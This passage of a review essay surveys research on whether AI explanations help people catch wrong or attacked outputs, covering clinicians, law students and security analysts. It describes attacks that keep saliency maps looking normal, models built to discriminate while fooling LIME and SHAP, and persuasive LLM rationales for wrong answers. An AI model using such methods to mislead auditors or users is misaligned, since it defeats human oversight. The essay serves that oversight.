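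Finally, people could easily recognise the objects in Folke's study. Someone shown an accordion already knew the right answer and only had to learn that the classifier might get it wrong. Most people can't identify 120 breeds of dog, so participants in the dog-breed study had no answer of their own to compare with the label. They needed evidence that distinguished one breed from another, which the heatmaps didn't provide. This matches the third view, that an explanation helps only if it makes the output easier to check.

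*Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024) found the same kind of harm in a similar task. In that study, 1,200 people identified biological species, which also requires specialist knowledge. AI assistance made their answers more accurate, but explanations made them copy the AI's predictions more often, including wrong ones. The study didn't test attacks.

The 2021 studies differed in task, image type and familiarity, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. Nguyen's own results suggest that familiarity is important. The task, classifier and attack stayed the same, but the effect of showing nearest examples on attacked images went from a four-point gain on ImageNet to a ten-point loss on dogs. However, the dog breeds also resembled one another more closely than most ImageNet categories do, which may explain some of the difference.

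### Earlier and later tests

An older experiment also used attacked images, and its researchers interpreted greater acceptance of the wrong labels as a success. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked photographs from 20 ImageNet categories and asked online workers whether the classifier's new label was relevant to each picture. Some workers saw the whole picture, while others saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked as most important for the label.

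Workers agreed with 22.0% of the labels when they saw the whole picture and 30.8% when they saw only the patches. Stock and Cisse concluded that explanations reduce the impact of attacks by making the resulting labels easier to understand. But for an operator who is supposed to reject wrong labels, this higher agreement would usually be overreliance.

Some of the extra agreement was reasonable. In one picture, the patches drew attention to a tripod that was there, so the label "tripod" was relevant even though it was not the official one. In others, hiding the surroundings made a wrong label such as "torch" or "honeycomb" seem plausible. The experiment can't separate the effects of highlighting evidence and hiding the rest of the picture, since nobody saw the patches and the whole image together. It also didn't include correctly labelled, unaltered pictures, so it can't measure how well people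 tell them from manipulated ones.

No one appears to have repeated Folke's or Nguyen's experiment with newer classifiers and published the results. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) describes a prototype in which analysts sort images into "poisoned" and "benign" piles. It proposes comparing the areas people look at with the areas an explanation highlights, since a mismatch might indicate a manipulated image or a faulty model. But it lists as an open question whether more robust explanations improve human performance.

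More recent work on robust explanations has measured people's opinions of saliency maps instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 small images. Each image had three maps: one from a normally trained model, one from a model trained to resist attacks, and one from a model that was also designed to produce smoother maps. The students rated whether each map contained enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings don't show whether the maps would help anyone reject a wrong label.

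## What happens when the attacker also shapes the explanation

Nguyen and colleagues attacked only the classifier's label and let the explanation software run as usual. An explanation depends on the input, the model and the program that produces the display, so a real attacker who controls any of these may also be able to change the explanation the operator sees.

### Separating the explanation from the output

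The best-known demonstrations date from 2017 to 2019 and used models that are now old. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs by amounts too small to see, so that the classifier gave the same label but the saliency map highlighted a different part of the picture. Similar changes also affected example-based explanations by altering which training images appeared to have influenced the output most.

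This can happen because many saliency maps depend on the gradient of the label's score. In a deep network, the gradient can differ sharply between two almost identical pictures that get the same label.

An attack like this leaves the label correct but could lead an operator to distrust it. Ghorbani and colleagues also warn that the attack could mislead a doctor who uses the explanation map to decide where to take a biopsy.

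Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, produced the more dangerous combination of a wrong label and a normal-looking attribution map. They attacked two image classifiers, each paired with four attribution methods, and assumed the attacker had full access to both the classifier and the method. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label in at least 96% of trials, with average confidence of 98% or more, while the maps stayed close to those for the unaltered photographs. The attack also worked on a skin cancer classifier.

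Ordinary attacks, which target only the label, often left maps that looked very different from the originals. Zhang and colleagues considered those images easy to identify from their maps, which supports the view that explanations can expose mistakes. But the researchers could compare each map with the original, which an operator couldn't do. In Nguyen's experiment, people who saw Grad-CAM maps rejected no more attacked images than people who saw no maps. An attacker who expects operators to look at the map can also make it resemble the original.

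Zhang's team suggests that the attack is possible because a map shows only part of what the classifier does. The attacker can change the label while leaving the part that the map shows almost unchanged.

A dishonest supplier could instead build a model that makes the explanation method produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of a record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that these copies often don't resemble real records, so a model can discriminate on real records but not on the copies. They built models that decided real cases purely on race or gender, then checked whether the explanations still ranked that feature first.

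| What the model predicted | Feature it used | Cases where LIME no longer ranked it first | Cases where SHAP no longer ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Whether a community had high violent crime | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| Whether a loan applicant was a good risk | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME because its contributions have to add up to a fixed total. The models disguised to fool SHAP also agreed with the original biased models on only 75% to 91% of real cases, whereas those that fooled LIME agreed on all of them.

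A feature list can expose an accidental shortcut, such as a patient ID number, because nobody designed the model to conceal it. Slack and colleagues show that such a list offers much less protection against a supplier who wants to hide what the model uses.

### Defences and later attacks

Zhang's team found that an attack on one type of map often failed against another, so a system could compare several types. They also trained explanation methods on attacked images, which made the explanations reflect the classifier's behavior more closely. Automatic detection was less dependable. One filter smoothed each image and checked whether the classifier's output changed. It caught 98.6% of attacked images in one test and 99.0% in another, but only 16.5% and 3.4% after the researchers adapted their attack to avoid it.

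The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists further defences, including more focused data sampling and constraints on the model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another for LIME and SHAP. Attacks have developed too. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) demonstrates a way to hide unfair scoring from SHAP without training a model, and describes reliable detection of more complicated versions of the attack as an open problem.

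In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method that doesn't use altered copies. It uses the model's outputs on existing cases to learn how much each feature's value helps predict the output. They compared it with SHAP and LIME in two constructed tests, one with a feature that predicted the model's behaviour and one with a feature that didn't. Only their method identified the first as important and the second as unimportant. They also describe it as invulnerable to adversarial attacks that affect other explanation methods.

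Working without altered copies closes the loophole that Slack's team used, but the explanation may then include features that help predict the output without affecting it. If a model used only race, for example, a person's neighbourhood might still predict its decisions. Rawal and colleagues treat this as an advantage because it lets them explain outputs using information that the model never received. However, an operator could easily mistake such a feature for what caused the decision.

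Any such method also seems limited in what it can guarantee. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that an unfair model can pass as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model directly. The review adds that auditing with explanations can still be useful in practice.

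These experiments show what attackers can do to software, but not whether people would notice.

### Law students and a biased bail model

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested misleading explanations on people who knew something about the subject. They started from the fact that an explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still give the wrong reason. For example, if two measurements always have the same value and the model uses only the second, an explanation that names only the first will match every output. Real features rarely match this closely, but a postcode can often stand in for race.

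The researchers asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts a model should use to judge whether a defendant was too risky to release. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and they most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They produced three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that matched the model's outputs in 97% to 99% of cases. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of these explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

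| What students saw | Mentioned race and gender | Mentioned jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a rise from 9% to 88% is too large to dismiss as chance. It happened even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' knowledge didn't protect them because they used it to look for objectionable features, which the researchers had removed.

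Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Asking the right question can defeat this kind of deception, but the person has to think of the question and the software's answer has to be accurate.

This experiment applies more to overseers than to operators, because the students judged a whole model from a summary of its rules and did not accept or reject decisions about individual defendants.

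### Adjusting feature scores to steer decisions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did ask people to decide individual cases. Their participants judged one of the following:

- whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year
- whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- whether a piece of text was biased
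- whether a piece of text was toxic

Participants saw an AI's recommendation and a score for how much each feature contributed to it. The recommendation was right 62% to 86% of the time, depending on the task.

The researchers recorded how 272 people responded to such recommendations and explanations. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict people's final decisions, which it did with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then used the network to find feature scores that were likely to push people towards a chosen decision but still supported the AI's recommendation overall. They needed only the AI's recommendations and the records of how people behaved, not access to the AI itself.

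In the adversarial test, the researchers tried to make participants reach discriminatory decisions, such as judging that men had high incomes and women had low ones, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Some participants saw the altered scores, while others saw SHAP or LIME scores. The AI recommendations were the same for every group.

Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. In the income task, for example, they compared false positive rates, meaning how often participants wrongly judged low-earning men and low-earning women to have high incomes. With altered scores, the gap in false positives was significantly more unfair in the income and reoffending tasks, and marginally so in the toxicity task. In the bias task, the significant change was in false negatives, meaning biased texts that people judged unbiased. The altered explanations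 therefore made decisions less fair by at least one measure in every task, though the evidence for toxicity was weak.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the genuine ones, and trusted the AI about as much. The researchers conclude that people generally didn't notice anything abnormal. That is plausible, but each participant saw only one type of explanation, so had nothing to compare it with. A questionnaire about usefulness is also a weaker test than asking people directly whether someone had tampered with the scores.

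The same technique could improve decisions. In a separate test, Li and Yin estimated the best answer to each case by combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements, then adjusted the feature scores to steer participants towards it. Participants were significantly more accurate with the adjusted scores than with SHAP or LIME in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where they were already more than 80% accurate.

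The altered scores did not come from the AI's reasoning in either test. They worked because they influenced people, so a display that improves decisions doesn't necessarily describe the model's reasoning accurately. Because every group saw some kind of explanation, the experiments show that altered scores can be worse or better than ordinary ones, but not whether people would have been safer with no explanation.

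### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models give an attacker more freedom, because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies an attacker who can influence the wording of the explanation, for example by tampering with the language model's instructions, but can't change the question or the AI's answer.

The study's 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worked through 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, business, history and mathematics. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30, and every answer came with a generated rationale.

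The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, write rationales for an answer they gave it. They varied the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout it was told to use. A second language model rated how convincing each rationale was, and the researchers removed the weakest.

In one example, the AI was asked what stops food entering the larynx during swallowing, and it answered "upward movement of the epiglottis". The epiglottis actually folds downwards. The rationale included a comparison of the epiglottis to "a smart lid", a citation of a physiology textbook with its ISBN, and praise for the reader's intuition.

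Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and then gave a reason for the rating. They could say that the explanation was or wasn't convincing, that they were confident in the answer regardless of the explanation, or that they did or didn't trust AI models. The table shows average trust. The averages for all judgements, and some of the averages by difficulty, come from combining other published results.

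| Judgements | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 | 0.38 |
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 0.06 |
| Relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 1.29 |
| Relied on their view of AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | 1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | −0.20 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the judgements in which people relied on the explanation, about 65% of the total. In these, trust was almost the same for wrong and right answers, and the small difference could easily be chance. When people relied on prior knowledge, they trusted explanations for right answers much more than explanations for wrong ones.

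Each row groups judgements rather than people, so the same participant could rely on the explanation for a chemistry question and on prior knowledge for a history question. Participants also gave their reason after rating their trust. Someone who recognised a wrong answer might give it a low rating and then say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would keep that judgement out of the explanation row. The near-tie in that row may therefore be partly due to the exclusion of such judgements.

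Across all judgements, people trusted explanations for right answers about 0.2 standard deviations more than explanations for wrong ones. The effect is small, but it means the wrong answers weren't completely convincing.

The results by difficulty are more useful because the researchers used ratings from GPT-4o, another language model, to set the difficulty before anyone answered. People were much more suspicious of wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted explanations for wrong answers slightly more than those for right ones. This fits the view that explanations help only when people can check the output.

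The gap in trust between wrong and right answers also varied by subject. Trust was 0.34 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones in biology, medicine and health, and 0.51 points higher in business. It was 1.0 to 1.3 points lower for wrong answers in mathematics and logic, politics and history, and social sciences and law.

The most trusted rationales sounded like an expert had written them. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The researchers also ranked 126 combinations of styles, but the exact ranking is unreliable because each combination received an average of only about 45 ratings for wrong answers.

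### What the study of persuasive reasons can show

The main weakness of the design is that everyone saw an explanation with every answer. The study compared wrong answers with persuasive explanations to right answers with valid ones, so it mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the answers. A hard question may have a wrong option that looks more plausible than the right one, and people might prefer it even if they saw no explanation. The study can't show whether the explanations raised trust in wrong answers, lowered it or had no effect.

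The study also measured stated trust rather than acceptance. On the sample screen, participants rate how much they trust the explanation, which isn't quite the same as trusting the answer. The average rating of 4.53 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, and it can't be converted into a share of wrong answers that people would have accepted. Someone who gave a 4 might reject the answer if a patient's safety depended on it, or accept it to save time.

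Each person gave 40 answers, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The analyses by reason and by difficulty account for this, but those by subject, age and education treat every rating as independent. For example, the finding that people aged 65 or older were the most sceptical of wrong answers rests on 190 ratings from five people, so its p-value of 0.0003 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

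A similar problem affects the claim that repeated attacks wear down trust. The researchers counted a rating of 1 to 3 for a wrong answer as a detected attack, and found that longer runs of detected attacks preceded lower trust in the next explanation. But people who distrust everything will also have long runs of low ratings. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between people, trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session.

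The conditions differed from most workplaces in two other ways. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. The survey also warned participants who left the page and excluded nine who had done so more than five times. This helped keep people focused, but it discouraged them from looking up claims they doubted, such as the one about the epiglottis.

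That may be why citations seemed to help the attacker here, whereas links to sources helped people judge answers better in Kim and colleagues' study. A reference that nobody opens only makes the explanation look authoritative. Fan's team suggests having software check every citation and figure in a rationale and label those it can't verify, but they didn't test this.

The study shows that people's trust in a rationale can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, especially when the question is hard. But it doesn't show that a persuasive rationale makes an operator accept a wrong output they would otherwise have rejected.

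### When the reasons are not the model's own

Generated rationales can mislead without any attacker, because the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. In Fan's experiment, the researchers chose every answer and told Llama to assume it was correct. Even the rationales for right answers therefore didn't describe how the model had solved the question, yet people gave them an average rating of 4.81. In ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer, but Fan and colleagues cite research by Arcuschin and co-authors (2025) showing that models' written step-by-step reasoning isn't always faithful to how they reach their answers. They also note that tests of faithfulness, including one by Matton and co-authors (2025), compare the explanation with the model and don't examine its effect on readers. An operator usually can't make that comparison, and even a faithful rationale can lead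 to a wrong answer. It is safer to treat a generated rationale as a set of claims to check against the patient's record or another independent source.

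## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong and explains itself

Most participants in the experiments so far had no professional training in the task, whereas clinicians know more about what they are judging. A doctor who sees a heatmap over a patient's collarbones should realise that pneumonia would not be there, and a dermatologist can check whether a mole has the grey patterns described in an AI's explanation.

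### How strongly wrong advice pulls clinicians

Professional knowledge only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice when there is no explanation. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. He also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. He cautions that such evidence comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

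*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites two experiments in which doctors received wrong AI advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with the advice, which was about a skin problem. In the other, on radiology, specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting wrong advice, but it still affected them. Wrong advice therefore misleads doctors often enough that explanations could help a lot.

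### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large randomised test of whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI outputs. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

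Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

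Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance about four times as much as the standard ones helped it. With heatmaps, clinicians recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, made performance slightly worse, or helped modestly. The data are much harder to reconcile with a full recovery, since even 7.2 points is less than two thirds of the average loss.

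The result also gives little support to the idea that heatmaps simply make people agree with the AI more. If that were their only effect, clinicians' accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further when they saw the heatmaps. The best estimate is a small rise, although the interval also includes a small fall.

If these estimates held for other mixtures of cases, AI advice without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about 20% of predictions were biased. With heatmaps, that threshold would be about 33%. The differences behind this gap could be due to chance.

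The study is discouraging because the heatmaps showed the fault. For the standard model, they highlighted clinically relevant areas of the lungs. In one example from a biased model, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because the researchers had trained that model to estimate age, and low bone density is a sign of age. They then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

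The accuracy figures don't show whether the clinicians missed the fault or noticed it and accepted the prediction anyway. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

That may be why explanations seemed to help so much more in the wolf and husky study. Most of its participants mentioned snow after seeing the explanations, but snow is easy to name, and the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked. Highlighted vertebrae don't make it obvious to a busy clinician that a model is estimating age. The clinicians also had to diagnose a patient, using symptoms and blood results as well as the X-ray.

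A biased model is only a partial substitute for a manipulated one, because its errors follow a pattern. Someone who used the age-biased model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient. An attacker can choose patients who have nothing in common and, as Zhang and colleagues demonstrated on other images, can keep the heatmap looking normal. Clinicians in the Michigan study therefore probably had a better chance of noticing the fault than they would have had against a careful attacker. But each saw only three biased predictions, so they had little opportunity to learn the pattern.

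### Written reasons and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Jabbour's team tested only heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations and also measured whether each explanation was correct. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, and the mistakes were ordinary errors by a real model. Participants saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers offered double pay to the top fifth of performers. They told participants that the four sets came from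 different AI systems, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can be largely correct even when the advice is wrong. It might accurately describe a shadow at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. The researchers split the explanations into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half. They expected explanations to help when good ones came with right advice and poor ones came with wrong advice.

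Averaged over all cases, the four displays produced no significant difference in accuracy. The differences appeared once the researchers separated right advice from wrong.

| Advice and explanation | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Text against text with heatmap | −7.3 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
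| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against text with heatmap | +5.7 |
| Quality matched the advice | Text with heatmap against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Quality didn't match the advice | Heatmap against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Quality didn't match the advice | Text with heatmap against no explanation | −3.9 |

Text explanations made people more likely to accept whatever the AI suggested. They agreed with 67.3% of suggestions when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. The added agreement helped when good advice came with a poor explanation, but it hurt when the advice was wrong. It hurt most when a wrong suggestion came with one of the better explanations, which made people 10.1 points more likely to agree than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave reasons that the radiologists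 had rated highly.

Adding a heatmap to the text removed much of this overreliance. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, people were right about 84% of the time with both, 79% with the heatmap alone, and 77% with text alone or no explanation. Kayser's team suggests that people combined visual and written clues to work out whether the AI was right. When people correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, as one would expect if a bad heatmap had alerted them to the error.

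This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help people with relevant training notice mistakes, but some of the differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The benefit of the combined display on matched cases remained significant. The last difference in the table was not significant even before correction (p = 0.06).

The gain also depended on wrong advice coming with a poor explanation. An attacker would avoid that, and the operator has no way to ensure it. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, people did better with no explanation than with a heatmap, and probably better than with both types of explanation together.

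On average, participants ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, and they thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. They also took longer on cases with explanations, spending 43.1 seconds when shown both text and a heatmap, compared with 36.0 seconds when shown neither.

### When the AI is mostly right

A display that does little to help clinicians reject wrong advice might still be worth having if it helps them use good advice. Several studies have tested this with AI systems that were usually or always right, with mixed results.

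*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in close-up photographs. The AI named the visual features behind its diagnosis, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined where it had found them. This is much closer to a dermatologist's own reasoning than a plain heatmap. Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

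The explanations increased clinicians' agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% of diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The second view predicts a rise, but the interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own by 12.3%, although their accuracy improved little.

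*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by much the same group. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's answer alone, then the same 16 with explanations. Overall accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The researchers point out that this classifier was more accurate than the earlier one and showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one showed all of its explanations. The dermatologists also had less to do because they no longer rated their trust and confidence. Seeing the same images a second time may also have contributed, although the researchers think the dermatologists were unlikely to remember them.

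The published accuracy figures don't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes or only accepted more of its good advice. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Accuracy rose by more than that, so greater agreement doesn't obviously explain the whole gain, but the two figures come from different subsets of participants.

Neurosurgeons gained little from explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes it prompted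 were for the worse.

In intensive care, adding a list of features to an AI's advice barely changed how much the advice influenced doses. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with a list of the most important features. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the lists did not predict whether they followed the advice. Nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients, so the study measures how explanations influenced the doctors, not whether they were right to follow the advice.

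Expertise may affect who benefits from explanations, but the evidence is weak. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), marks showing where a problem lay on the X-ray raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two gains is small enough to be chance. All the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether the marks would have made physicians accept wrong advice.

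In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no link with years of experience.

### Separating the AI's mistakes from its successes

Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's advice even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them.

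The two favourable studies had 10 and 16 participants and used displays designed to slow people down. One presented the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The review also mentions a much larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar failure in psychiatry, where explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about medication.

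Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reported results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. They tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these examinations, so its mistakes were ordinary errors that hospitals might well encounter. Participants looked for an abnormality and gave an answer, answered again after seeing the AI's heatmap, and gave a final answer after seeing its diagnosis and confidence score.

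| Participants and advice | Before AI | After heatmap | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. More than half of each group's loss came after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right, nearly all the improvement came from the diagnosis rather than the heatmap.

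The drops in accuracy on wrong advice may be due to chance, since the only significant changes were on examinations the AI got right and on those that contained an abnormality. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap alone lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%. Each person judged only three examinations, and many used a phone, on which hairline fractures are hard to see. The study also showed the heatmap before the diagnosis, whereas most displays present them together.

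### Doctors who rejected unsafe doses

Doctors did far better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor. They then saw an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, including a feature list and similar training cases. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

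Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If accepting means letting the dose go ahead, d′ is about 1.5, more than three times the figure Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Doctors would have either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In some trials, an experimenter playing the bedside nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

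The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether they contributed. Eye-tracking suggests that they were not the main reason. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 19 doctors with usable recordings looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. Nearly all the extra glances went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to how much they looked at them.

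The doctors had two other advantages. They had already chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate at which doctors stopped them. An experienced doctor can recognise a dangerous dose of noradrenaline without reading the AI's explanation. A smaller error would be harder to recognise, so an attacker who wanted a wrong dose to reach the patient would have good reason to keep the error small.

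## What security and fraud analysts do with explanations at work

Security and fraud analysts face people who try to deceive their systems, while clinicians mostly face accidental errors. People who write malware alter their files to look harmless, and fraudsters imitate ordinary customers. Of all the operators researchers have studied, these analysts are the most likely to encounter manipulated outputs.

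Many security analysts work in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones are real, which is called triage. They have little time for each alert. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, 62% of which analysts ignore.

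### Whether analysts open explanations

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research organisation, recorded what analysts did with explanations during live work (*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, 2022). An AI classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. A new tool explained the labels using TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. It listed the ten features that had most influenced the label, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed to a harmless file.

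Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. The researchers logged the analysts' clicks for 36 days before introducing the tool, when the analysts had only an older explanation display, and for 43 days afterwards. The logs covered 2,834 alerts. Analysts promoted 17 of these to "events", which get a deeper investigation, and the researchers examined only those 17.

| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
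|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events the classifier labelled malicious or benign | 9 | 7 |
| Events where analysts agreed with that label | 9 | 6 |

Analysts disagreed with the classifier only once, about a file it had labelled benign, and they did so without opening the explanation.

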